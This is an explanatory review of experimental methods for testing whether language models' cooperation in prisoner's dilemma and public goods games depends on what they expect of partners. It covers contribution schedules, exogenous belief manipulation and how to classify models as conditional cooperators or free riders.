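# Manipulating partner descriptions to test whether language models' cooperation depends on what they expect of a partner

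## Why one act of defection does not reveal a model's motive

In a social dilemma, each participant does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would do better if everyone cooperated. Economists have long studied such situations by having people play simple games for money. Researchers now give the same games to large language models, partly because companies deploy these models as agents that negotiate and buy things for users, which brings them into contact with other agents. Researchers usually describe a game in a prompt, ask the model for its move and count how often it cooperates.

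The amount a model contributes does not show why it chose that amount. Suppose two models each receive 20 tokens, can put any number of them into a common project, and both put in nothing. The first would have matched whatever the others gave, but it expected them to give nothing. The second would have kept its tokens even if everyone else had given everything. Credible information that the others cooperate would change the first model's choice but not the second's. To distinguish the two, researchers therefore vary the *partner description*, the text in the prompt that tells the model about the other player, and check whether the model's choice changes with it.

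The distinction matters because recent models defect almost every time in a plain *one-shot game*, a game played once with no later round for reward or punishment. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues found this in *CoopEval* (2026), and Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues confirmed it in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). The *CoopEval* prompts also told every model to maximise its own points, so some of the defection there may be the models following that instruction.

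### Two games, and the case for giving nothing

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In Tewolde and colleagues' version, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 point each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 3 points and the cooperator earns none. A defector therefore gets 3 points instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. This means that defection *strictly dominates* cooperation, or earns more whatever the partner does. Compared with defecting, cooperating always lowers the player's own score by 1 point and raises the partner's by 2.

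The linear public goods game carries the same conflict over to groups and to graded choices. Each of n players receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays m tokens to every player, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + m × total contributions

This is a dilemma only if m lies between 1/n and 1, the range that Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) use in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*. Each contributed token then returns less than one token to its giver but more than one token to the group as a whole.

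The reference case is *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001), in which four players each received 20 tokens and m was 0.4. Each contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group, including 0.4 to the contributor, who therefore loses 0.6. One player's payoffs are as follows.

| Own contribution | Others give 0 on average | Others give 10 on average | Others give 20 on average |
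|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 10 | 14 | 26 | 38 |
| 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |

Four full contributors earn 32 each and four free riders only 20, but within any column the top row is best, and the gap between rows is the same in every column. Writing g for the player's own contribution and G for the sum of the other three makes the reason visible:

payoff = 20 − 0.6g + 0.4G

The player's beliefs about the others affect its expected payoff only through G, and its own contribution g does not change the term containing G. Whatever probabilities the player assigns to the values of G, each token it contributes lowers its expected payoff by 0.6. A player motivated only by its own payoff therefore contributes nothing under any belief about the others. Expecting them to contribute more raises the payoff it expects but gives it no reason to contribute.

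The argument depends on the game being linear. In a threshold game, even a purely selfish player's contribution can depend on what it expects the others to give. De Oliveira, Spraggon and Denny (2016), in *Instrumenting Beliefs in Threshold Public Goods*, ran such a game with four players who had 10 cents each. If their contributions reached 20 cents, each player received 20 cents; if not, they lost whatever they had given. A player who expects 15 cents from the other three earns 25 cents by adding the missing 5, but only 10 by keeping everything.

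Repetition has a similar effect, since a selfish player may cooperate now to be repaid later. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in the first round, more than half the time in the ninth, and never in the tenth, when the partner could no longer respond. To remove this motive, Fischbacher and colleagues had their subjects play only once and told them so.

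The dominance argument also depends on treating the others' choices as fixed. If a partner decides exactly as the player does, the player's cooperation is evidence that the partner will cooperate, so a selfish player again has a reason to cooperate. Kundu and colleagues study this situation, which has to be interpreted separately.

### What a rising contribution can mean

In a one-shot linear game against independent partners, the best choice for a player who cares only about its own payoff doesn't depend on what it expects them to do. If a model nevertheless contributes more when it expects more cooperation, it either has a preference about the outcome or the players' conduct that goes beyond its own payoff, or misunderstands the game.

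A *conditional cooperator* contributes more when the others contribute more. Several preferences would produce this pattern, including a dislike of unequal payoffs, a wish to return kindness and a wish to conform, so the pattern alone does not show which one is behind it. A *free rider* contributes nothing, and an *unconditional cooperator* contributes the same positive amount, whatever the others contribute. According to *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, altruism and "warm glow", the satisfaction of giving itself, predict unconditional cooperation in the linear game, so a player can be generous without being a conditional cooperator.

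Gächter and Marino Fages represent a player's motive as an attitude a, a function that gives the player's contribution for every possible average contribution of the others. The player also has a belief b about what that average will be, and the observed contribution is a(b). The matching player from the opening example has a(b) = b with b = 0, and the free rider has a(b) = 0 for every b, so both give zero. A single move reveals only one value of the function, at a belief the experimenter has not observed, and repeating the same prompt does not reveal the other values.

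Cooperation is as hard to interpret as defection. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of decisions when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners between rounds. The Qwen model cooperated in every round of both conditions. Both an unconditional cooperator and a conditional cooperator that expects every new partner to cooperate would behave this way.

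Even in people, misunderstanding is a serious alternative to preference as an explanation of behaviour. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016), in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, found that people sort into the same behavioural types when they play with computers, where there is nobody to be fair to. Wang and colleagues (2024) disputed the conclusion, classifying no more than 4% of their own subjects as confused. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that even after passing a quiz on the incentives, 74% of the subjects in one of those experiments gave the wrong answer when asked whether the earnings-maximising contribution depends on what others contribute. One plausible error is to think that one's choice can influence the others within the same round. A subject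 who believes this would look like a cooperator while trying only to earn more money.

Language models make errors of their own. Tewolde and colleagues saw GPT-4o, the one older model in their set, work out that an action was dominant and then pick at random to "stay unpredictable". A cooperative move picked this way is not evidence of a concern for fairness or of what the model expected.

### Why asking for a prediction is not enough

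An experimenter can ask the model what its partner will do, record the answer as a *stated prediction*, and check whether higher predictions go with higher contributions. Conditional cooperation would produce this correlation, but other things produce it too.

The choice may shape the prediction, so that a model asked to forecast its partner's move just after defecting gives a forecast that fits the defection. People tend to overestimate how many others choose as they do, which psychologists call the "false consensus effect". Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, tested for this effect in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. They gave each model everyday stories with two options, told it in the prompt which option it had supposedly picked, and asked what share of the public would agree. Every model showed the effect in three of the four stories. In one about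 term papers, Claude 3's estimate differed by 20 percentage points depending on the option assigned to it. These models are old, but *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related bias, in which a model's own earlier answer skewed its later confidence estimates.

A third factor, such as training, can also affect both what a model expects of a partner and how generously it acts. *Social Priors* (2026) compares models after prosocial and after antisocial training in a trust game, in which one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. When the models had no record of the partner's behaviour, the prosocial versions expected more money back and also sent more to an unfamiliar person. Pooling these models would show a correlation between expectation and generosity, but the training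 had changed both. Generosity can also change without a matching change in expectation. The open model OLMo sent $3.4 after prosocial training and $1.1 after antisocial training, although it expected a slightly lower return after prosocial training ($12.6 against $13.2).

How badly a correlation between expectations and cooperation misleads depends on the setting, and the clearest measurement comes from a field experiment on people. Every semester the University of Zurich asks its students whether they want to donate to two charitable funds. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-social Behavior*, asked some of them to guess what share of students contributed. Students with higher guesses gave more often, and the correlation implied that raising a student's expectation from 46% to 64% would raise the chance of a donation by about 11.5 percentage points. Frey and Meier also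 had the university tell 1,000 students that 64% had contributed in the past and another 1,000 that 46% had, both true figures for different periods. The raw difference in donations was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Controlling for past donations brought the estimate to 4.6 points, still less than half of what the correlation implied. The same control in the analysis of guesses cut the implied effect from 11.5 to 5.3 points, which suggests that much of the original correlation reflected how inclined students already were to give.

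Laboratory results are less uniform. Smith (2012), in *Estimating the causal effect of beliefs on contributions*, found that beliefs affect contributions in repeated public goods games about half as much as ordinary regression indicates. Smith's 2015 paper, *Modeling the dynamics of contributions and beliefs in repeated public good games*, estimates the reverse influence, of contributions on beliefs. But de Oliveira and colleagues showed players ten real contributions from earlier participants, used that information to isolate the effect of belief, and found no sign that the ordinary estimate was biased. They report the same for the trust game that Costa-Gomes, Huck and Weizsäcker studied in *Beliefs and actions in the trust game* (2014). They point out that Smith's subjects, unlike theirs, stated their belief on the same screen as their contribution, which may have encouraged them to make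 the two agree. So experiments can avoid the bias, but the correlation alone doesn't show whether a given experiment has done so.

If a language model defects in every run, its choices don't vary, so they can't be correlated with anything. When Choi and colleagues let GPT-4 choose freely in their stories, it picked the same option in all 40 runs of three of the four stories, so they assigned the choices instead. It is also unclear whether a model acts on the predictions it states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) trained simple classifiers to read hidden features of a game, such as an opponent's strategy, from the internal activations of open-weight models. In most tests, these readings were more accurate than the models' stated answers, and the models often chose moves that didn't make good use of either.

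### Assigning the belief

Experimenters therefore try to set the model's belief about its partner themselves, by assigning partner descriptions independently of the model's own views. This is called an *exogenous belief manipulation*. For example, they might tell the model in one prompt that its partner cooperated in 90% of its past games, and in an otherwise identical prompt that it cooperated in 10%. Because the model's disposition did not affect which description it received, a systematic difference between its choices under the two prompts must come from the description. Experimenters can't draw the same conclusion from a belief they elicit from the model, because whatever produced the belief may also have produced the choice.

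Varying the description of a partner tests how the description affects cooperation, but does not directly test the effect of the model's belief about the partner. The model might disregard the stated record, or respond to it for a reason unrelated to its prediction, such as taking a high cooperation rate as a hint about what the experimenter wants. A careful design therefore still asks the model to predict what the partner will do. This serves as a *manipulation check*, a test of whether the description changed the prediction as intended.

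Three kinds of experiment follow this logic. With a stated record, the experimenter gives the model a figure or a history for the partner's past cooperation, and varies it. With a stated identity, the experimenter tells the model who or what the partner is, such as a human, a different model or a copy of itself, and the model must infer how such a partner will behave. With a *contribution schedule*, the experimenter asks how much the model would contribute for each possible average contribution of the others, so the model doesn't need to predict what they will do. Economists call this the *strategy method*.

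## Asking for a full contribution schedule

With a contribution schedule, the player's answers don't depend on its own forecast of what the others will give. The experimenter asks how much the player would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20 tokens. In the notation of Gächter and Marino Fages, the answers give the full attitude function a(b).

### The procedure with human subjects

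Fischbacher and colleagues explained the four-player game to their 44 subjects, then asked them ten control questions about the payoffs. Every subject answered all ten correctly. Each subject then made two decisions, with no time limit and without knowing what the other three players had decided.

Each subject first made an *unconditional contribution* by choosing how many of the 20 tokens to put into the project. A new screen then showed a table with one row for each of the 21 possible average contributions of the other three members, rounded to whole tokens. The subject had to enter a contribution in every row.

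The experimenters made both decisions potentially count for payment so that subjects would take both seriously. After everyone had finished, a randomly selected participant threw a four-sided die to pick one member of each group. That member contributed the amount given by their table, and the other three contributed their unconditional amounts.

The instructions contained worked examples of this kind. Suppose the four members make unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens, and the die picks the fourth. The other three gave 6 on average, so the fourth member's entry for 6 applies. If that entry is 5, the fourth member contributes 5 tokens instead of 10, and the project receives 4 + 6 + 8 + 5 = 23 tokens. Each member gets 9.2 tokens back, and the fourth ends with 20 − 5 + 9.2 = 24.2 tokens.

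A selfish player should enter zero in every row, because each token contributed loses the player 0.6 tokens net. The unconditional contribution is a slightly less clean measure because, as Fischbacher and colleagues point out, a selfish player who expects the fourth member to be a conditional cooperator might contribute to raise that member's contribution. But this incentive is weak. If the fourth member exactly matches the average, their response to an extra token returns only about 0.13 tokens to the player.

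Telling subjects about a partner's record shifts their expectations by an unknown amount. Someone who learns that a partner cooperated in 90% of past games may expect 90% cooperation next time, or 60%, or may distrust the figure. The table avoids this problem because each answer is conditional on the others' average contribution. The entry for 12 takes effect only if the others have given an average of 12, so a subject who expects an average of 3 has no reason to let that forecast affect it. Subjects with the same attitude should therefore fill in identical tables even if their forecasts differ.

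The table doesn't hold constant everything a subject might believe. An average of 10 could mean that all three gave 10, or that they gave 0, 10 and 20, and a subject who dislikes free riders may care which. The table also doesn't show what the subject actually expects, which is why Gächter and Marino Fages pair the schedule with an elicited belief.

### Whether people act as their schedules predict

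People might fill in a table one way and behave differently when they face a single real decision. As a first check, the 2001 data show that subjects who entered zero in all 21 rows contributed 2.0 tokens on average in their unconditional decision, while those classified as conditional cooperators from their tables contributed 8.4.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia (2012), in *The behavioral validity of the strategy method in public good experiments*, tested the match between schedules and direct play more thoroughly by having the same people do both. People identified as conditional cooperators from their schedules also cooperated conditionally in direct play, and the free riders contributed less than everyone else. Agreement was best in the one-shot game and in the late rounds of the repeated game. Most inconsistencies came early in the experiment, and Fischbacher, Gächter and Quercia attribute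 them to strategic behaviour. In an earlier version of the paper, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) report that the free riders deviated most, because they contributed during the first half of direct play. A selfish player can have good reason to do that while rounds remain, so this mismatch is not strong evidence against the schedules.

Schedules seem better at sorting people than at predicting how much they give. Burlando and Guala, in *Conditional cooperation*, judged the method roughly adequate for classification but found that it underestimates what conditional cooperators contribute in the ordinary game. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, found that people in the prisoner's dilemma also chose more selfishly under the strategy method than their beliefs and simultaneous choices would predict. The whole gap came from conditional cooperators who expected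 little cooperation from others.

A schedule can also predict behaviour well without measuring concern for other people. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guerin (2021), in *The strategy method conflates confusion with conditional cooperation in public goods games*, had 845 participants fill in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers. 69% cooperated conditionally with the computers, which gain nothing from a contribution. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and did not cooperate with computers, as someone with a social preference would. If subjects misunderstand the game in the same way when they fill in the table and when they choose directly, their answers will agree, but neither will correctly measure their motives.

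### Running the procedure on a model

A researcher studying a language model first has to decide whether to ask for the whole schedule in one prompt or for each entry in a fresh context, where the model sees none of the other cases. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, collected all the entries of a short schedule in one reply. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, sent a separate prompt for each entry.

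A single prompt is closer to what human subjects saw. But a model writes its entries one after another with the earlier ones in view, so a smoothly rising schedule may only show that the model is continuing a pattern of numbers. The full list also shows the model what the experimenter is varying. With separate prompts, each answer can depend only on the case in that prompt, but the researcher has to assemble the schedule from many calls.

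The order of the entries matters only when the model answers them in a single context. Rows that run from 0 to 20 encourage answers that also rise, so a careful researcher would also run the table in descending and shuffled order and check that the pattern holds. Asking for each entry in a separate call removes the problem, as long as each call starts a new conversation so the model can't see its earlier answers.

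The number of repetitions depends on the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, so repeating a prompt adds little. At higher temperatures, each entry becomes an average over several replies. More replies make that average more precise, but they still come from one model and can't represent a varied group of people. Teo found that raising the temperature widened the spread of contributions around a single central value but didn't produce the mixture of types found in a human sample.

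Temperature may also affect the shape of the schedule. Random variation tends to raise a low answer when the others give 0 and lower a high answer when they give 20. This flattens the schedule, so results from one temperature are hard to generalise to others.

Researchers must also choose whether the model reasons before it answers, which could change the result a lot. Teo asked for only a number. Lu and colleagues limited replies to 20 characters and discarded the 3.2% that broke the required format, for example by starting with free-form reasoning. According to the full title of *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models "become free-riders in public goods games". That paper concerns groups that could also punish and reward each other, so it doesn't provide schedules, but it is reason enough to run a model both with and without reasoning, or at least in the mode people will use.

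Finally, the experiment needs a substitute for payment. Evidence from human subjects suggests money matters less here than one might expect. After their experiment, Fischbacher and colleagues had subjects fill in the table again in an unpaid questionnaire, and the answers were almost identical. However, the subjects had just completed the paid version and may have repeated their earlier answers.

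Lu and colleagues found that imaginary stakes had little effect on GPT-4o's cooperation. Raising the stated value of a point from $0.50 to $50 or $5,000 changed the model's average cooperation rates in a sequential prisoner's dilemma by at most 6 percentage points.

Telling the model to earn as much as possible is a worse substitute. In their standard prompt, Lu and colleagues told the model to choose whatever it thought would maximise its points. A model that follows this instruction correctly will defect in every case, so its schedule will look like a free rider's whatever it would have done without the instruction. Teo's neutral prompt suits the purpose better because it explained the payoffs without giving the model a goal. It also replaced the die with a supposition: "Suppose the other 3 participants each place 12 tokens in the pot this round."

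### Teo's schedules for Qwen 2.5

Teo measured schedules for three models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The stated contribution of the others ranged from 0 to 20 in steps of 2. Each model answered twenty times at each of these eleven values, which gave 220 answers per model at each of five temperatures.

Teo then fitted a straight line to each schedule. The line's slope, called the *schedule slope*, is how many more tokens the model contributes when the others' average contribution rises by one token. Free riders and unconditional cooperators both have a slope of 0, while a player who exactly matches the others' average has a slope of 1.

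| Model | Slope at temperature 0.7 (standard error) | Range of slopes over five temperatures | Average change per round in repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.12 to 0.23 | +0.13 tokens |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.27 (0.17) | 0.25 to 0.34 | +0.13 tokens |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.57 (0.09) | 0.47 to 0.70 | +0.15 tokens |

As the others go from giving nothing to giving everything, the largest model's fitted contribution rises by about 11 tokens and the smallest model's by fewer than 4. The slope rises with model size at every temperature. Teo places the 32B model's slope within a band of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators, citing Fischbacher and colleagues' 2001 experiment. But their paper gives only the contribution schedules, not slopes, so the band is best treated as approximate.

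The result for the 7B model is much less certain. Its slope is less than two standard errors from zero, so the data don't establish that the model responds to the others' contributions at all.

More repetitions probably wouldn't help, because the standard error stays between 0.16 and 0.18 at every temperature, even though sampling noise should grow as the temperature rises. If Teo had fitted the line to all 220 answers separately, a standard error of 0.17 would mean they missed the line by about 16 tokens on average, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 20. If he fitted it to the eleven averages instead, the typical miss would be about 3.6 tokens. The most likely explanation is that the 7B model's schedule is not a straight line. It might jump at some point, or rise and then fall, and a single slope would hide either pattern.

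Even the 32B model's clear slope is ambiguous in a way that the human experiment avoided. Teo calls the elicitation single-shot, but the prompt describes a ten-round game with the same four participants, who see each other's contributions after every round. A selfish player in that game may match the others' contributions to keep them cooperating, so a rising schedule doesn't have to reflect a willingness to cooperate for its own sake.

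Some of Teo's other results count against this strategic explanation. When told that the current round was the last, the 32B model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature. A model that contributed only to protect its future earnings should have stopped. But the 32B model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it does react to how the prompt describes the future. Removing the ten rounds from the prompt would easily settle the matter.

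Teo also had the models play all ten rounds in groups of four, and compared them with 96 people who had played the same game in St. Gallen. The people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. At every model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the models' average contributions stayed nearly flat or rose slightly. A few combinations of settings produced a decline, but the steepest was 0.63 tokens a round, in a 3B model whose prompt framed the game as a competition.

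Teo concludes that the models can respond to a stated contribution but do not update their beliefs as the game goes on. The slopes don't fully support this conclusion. Fischbacher and colleagues argue that human contributions spiral downwards because most conditional cooperators give somewhat less than the others do. Whether this happens depends on the height of the schedule as well as its slope.

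Suppose four identical players each give 0.57 tokens for every token the others gave on average in the previous round. If they start at 8 tokens, they give 4.6 in the next round and 2.6 in the one after. Now suppose they have the same slope of 0.57 but give 5 tokens when the others give nothing. Starting from 8, they give 9.6, then 10.4, and settle near 11.6. Their contributions rise even though they respond to each other in every round. Teo reports the slopes but not how much the models give when the others give nothing, so the flat or rising play might be exactly what the models' schedules imply.

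Newer models show the same contrast with people. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), seven of eleven models contributed more at the end of a repeated public goods game than at the start, three contributed the same amount, and only one contributed less. In the same environment, the contributions of a scripted conditional cooperator based on the 2001 experiment fell from 48% to 7% of its endowment, so the setting allows a human-like decline. Either the models' schedules differ from human ones or the models don't apply their schedules from round to round, and only measuring the schedules would show which.

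Nobody appears to have published a full contribution schedule for a frontier model of 2026. Qwen 2.5 dates from 2024, and even its 32B version is small by current standards, so the rise in slope with size may not continue in frontier models. Testing this would cost little, since Teo's procedure takes only 220 short replies per model and temperature.

The closest substitute for a schedule comes from *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), which tested five recent models, including Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, in a collective-risk game, where group members risk losing what they have kept if their total contributions miss a target. Each model played with five scripted partners who followed fixed rules, such as always giving nothing or always giving 4. In some of these groups, giving nothing was the best choice because any contribution was a loss to the model, but every model still contributed.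 Two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. This looks more like a fixed habit than a response to the partners, but a game with a target and several rounds gives players other reasons to contribute, so it can't replace a one-shot schedule.

In Affonso's ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and did so even after its partner had defected, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. These results also give only a partial view, because they don't separate a model's reaction to the last move from its plans for later rounds. Recent models almost always defect in plain one-shot games, so a model that is forgiving over ten rounds could still produce a schedule of zeros.

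### The second mover as a two-entry schedule

The prisoner's dilemma has a much shorter schedule. In the sequential version, the second player chooses after seeing the first player's move. If the experimenter asks the second player in advance how it would respond to cooperation and to defection, the two answers form the full schedule. A conditional cooperator cooperates only if the first player does, a free rider never cooperates, and an unconditional cooperator always does.

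Defecting still earns the second mover more in both cases. In one version that Lu and colleagues used, it earns 90 points instead of 65 against a cooperator, and 25 instead of 10 against a defector.

Lu and colleagues adapted the game from an experiment that Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) ran with 112 people. The model answered for both roles and estimated what share of other participants would cooperate in each role. They ran 50 sessions at temperature 1 for each of six payoff versions. Their main model was the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

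| Player and instructions | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| People | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt | 98% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, original instructions for human subjects | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, standard prompt reworded to make it purely self-interested | 100% | 34% |
| o3-mini, standard prompt | 1% | 0% |
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 1% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of how GPT-4o responds when the first mover defects. They write in the main text that its cooperation drops close to zero, but in a footnote that it continues to cooperate. The results for the separate prompts show that the main text is correct for the standard prompt, a short version of the instructions that Lu and colleagues had rewritten for the model, and that the footnote is correct for the original laboratory instructions, which they used as a robustness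 check.

They call the two patterns "qualitatively similar", which is fair for the response to cooperation but wrong for the response to defection, which determines how the model is classified. GPT-4o looks like an almost perfect conditional cooperator under the standard prompt and an unconditional cooperator under the original instructions. The two prompts differ in length, in currency and in whether they tell the model to maximise its points, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

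The result for the self-interested version is also hard to explain as a preference. Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to earn as many points as possible for itself, and it still cooperated almost every time after a cooperative move. After a defection, it cooperated more often than under the standard prompt, although doing so only loses the second mover points. It seems likely that GPT-4o did not work out the payoffs, or did not act on them. Its behaviour across the payoff versions also suggests this. People cooperated after cooperation 15% of the time in the version where doing so lost them the most points and 50% in the version where it lost them the fewest, while GPT-4o stayed between 90% and 100%.

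The answer format may have contributed too. The prompt coded cooperation as 1 and defection as 0 for every choice, and gave two sample answers. The first began with 1, 1, 0, meaning cooperate as first mover, cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection. GPT-4o usually gave these same answers to the standard prompt. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini and o4-mini chose differently under the same prompt. Still, a cleaner design would vary the sample answers or leave them out.

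These two small reasoning models almost always produced the free rider's schedule. But the standard prompt had told them to maximise their points, and defecting in both cases is the correct way to do that. Lu and colleagues report no results for them under the original instructions, which contain no such line about the choices, so the zeros could reflect either an unwillingness to cooperate or obedience to the prompt.

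## Sorting models into conditional cooperators and free riders

A contribution schedule can hold 21 numbers, so researchers usually reduce it to a type. Fischbacher and colleagues classified subjects as free riders only if they entered 0 in every row, and as conditional cooperators if their entries rose with the others' average contribution and never fell. They also included as conditional cooperators subjects whose entries sometimes fell, if the entries had a positive Spearman rank correlation with the others' average, significant at the 1% level. This statistic measures how consistently two lists rise together, but not how much they rise.

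By these rules, 22 of the 44 subjects (50%) were conditional cooperators and 13 (30%) were free riders. Six more (14%) had "hump-shaped" schedules: they roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens and then gave steadily less. The other three fitted none of these types, and one of them gave a single token in every row. Only four of the conditional cooperators matched the others' average in every row, and only 11.9% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were above it.

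Later samples contain fewer free riders. In *Conditional cooperation: Review and refinement*, Thöni and Volk (2018) collected data from 17 replications, with more than 7,000 observations. They found that researchers had applied the classification criteria inconsistently, but conditional cooperation remained the main pattern after they refined the criteria. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found 61.3% conditional cooperators, 19.2% free riders and 10.4% "triangle" cooperators, whose schedules rise and then fall. About one free rider in five is therefore a better human baseline for comparing models than one in three.

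### Three schedules compared

Suppose three players each state a contribution for six possible averages of the others.

| Others' average | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | Mean | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 6.7 | 0.66 |
| Player B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player C | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

With x for the others' average and y for the player's own contribution, the slope of the best-fitting line for player A is

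slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)² = 184 / 280 ≈ 0.66

Player A is a conditional cooperator because A gives more whenever the others give more. Like most human conditional cooperators, A gives less than the others' average whenever that average is above 0. Player B is a free rider. Player C is an unconditional cooperator who gives almost twice as much on average as A, but C's schedule has the same slope as B's. Slope alone therefore can't distinguish B from C, so it should be reported with the player's average contribution.

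A player's type also depends on the sorting rule. In *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022) use a second scheme with five typical schedules: giving nothing, giving half the others' average, matching it, always giving 10 and always giving 20. They add up the absolute differences between a player's entries and each typical schedule, then assign the player to the schedule with the smallest total. Player A is 10 tokens away from half-matching and 20 from full matching, which makes A a "weak" conditional cooperator. Player C is nearest to always giving 10.

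When Fallucchi and colleagues applied both schemes to the 2001 data, 30% of subjects were free riders under the original rule, but 43% were closest to giving nothing under the other scheme. The original rule uses a narrow definition of free riders and a broad one of conditional cooperators. For example, someone who gives nothing until the others average 10 tokens, and one token from then on, counts as a conditional cooperator with a slope of 0.07.

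Significance tests can be too strict for short schedules. Fallucchi and colleagues require a Spearman correlation significant at the 0.1% level, which is reasonable for schedules with 21 entries. With six entries, no schedule could pass, because even a perfectly rising one has a p-value of 2/720, or about 0.3%, in an exact two-sided test.

### Repeated samples are not different people

In a human experiment, "30% free riders" means that 30% of the people gave nothing in every row. If a researcher asks one model for 50 schedules and 15 are all zeros, the 30% is how often that model produces a free rider's schedule under that prompt, not the share of free riders among 50 participants.

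Averaging a model's replies can suggest behaviour that the model never shows. Suppose one model always gives half of the others' average contribution, while a second matches that average in half of its replies and gives nothing in the rest. When the others average 16 tokens, the first model always gives 8, and the second gives either 16 or 0. Both have an average contribution of 8 and an average slope of 0.5, but the first is a weak conditional cooperator, while the second switches between perfect matching and free riding.

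Differences of this size don't show up in published averages. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, OpenAI's o1-preview contributed 9.24 of 20 tokens on average, and o3-mini with little reasoning contributed 9.28. But o1-preview rarely gave anything near its average. It gave 5 tokens or fewer in 51% of its decisions and 15 or more in 44%, while o3-mini gave 5 or fewer in 7% and 15 or more in 0%. The game was repeated, so o1-preview may sometimes have switched between low and high contributions in response to earlier rounds.

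Researchers should therefore report the mean along with the full distribution of contributions at each level of the others' average, including how often the model gives nothing and how often it matches that average exactly. If the model fills in whole schedules, researchers can also classify each reply and report how often each type occurs.

This second step isn't possible when each entry has a separate prompt, because nothing links a zero in one row to an answer in another. The second model above might choose between two complete schedules, or it might pick each row's answer at random. Telling these cases apart requires asking for the whole schedule at once, which brings back the risk that the model simply continues a pattern of numbers.

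Even many replies to one wording don't show whether the model would behave the same way with another. Researchers need to test several wordings to make a claim about the model, and the sample size for that claim is the number of wordings, not the number of replies. Giving each copy of the model a different persona may create more variety, but the share of each type would then depend on which personas the researcher chose.

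Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, show how uniform recent models' answers can be. They ran 180 agents on each of three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon's Nova Pro. After eight periods of drawing on a shared stock, each agent stated how much it would withdraw for each of ten possible averages of the others' withdrawals. Between 92% and 100% of each model's agents were the same conditional type, and none were free riders.

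Downes and colleagues compare this with a free-rider share of roughly 30% in people, but acknowledge that their environment contained no real dilemma. It granted every withdrawal in full, so no agent could affect another. The absence of free riders is therefore weak evidence that the models are willing to cooperate. The uniformity is more informative, because one would expect it from sampling one model repeatedly instead of different people.

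### Labels based on amounts

Many studies of models label players by how much they give, without collecting a schedule. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues placed seven copies of a model in a 15-round public goods game. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. A copy counted as free riding in any round where it gave 5 tokens or fewer. By this measure, o1-mini free rode 69% of the time and o1-preview 51%, while GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 never did.

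This label could mean either that a player expects little from the others or that it is unwilling to give. Player A is clearly a conditional cooperator, but gives 5 tokens when the others average 8, so the rule would count A as a free rider in any group that averages 8 or less. The problem is worse when cooperation collapses, because a conditional cooperator and a free rider act the same way once the others give nothing. In the o1-mini groups, for example, contributions declined towards zero over the game.

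High contributions are also ambiguous, because a selfish player in the group with sanctions may give to earn rewards or avoid punishment. In one explanation for contributing all 20 tokens, Llama 3.3 mentioned its own payoff and its influence on the others' rewards and punishments.

An explanation from o1-mini points more clearly to unwillingness to contribute. The model noted that the others had usually given around 10 tokens, then wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". If it expected them to give about 10 again, pessimism about the others doesn't explain why it gave nothing. But this is a single example that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues picked as an illustration, and a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice. The evidence for o1-preview is also limited, because it was run only once due to budget limits.

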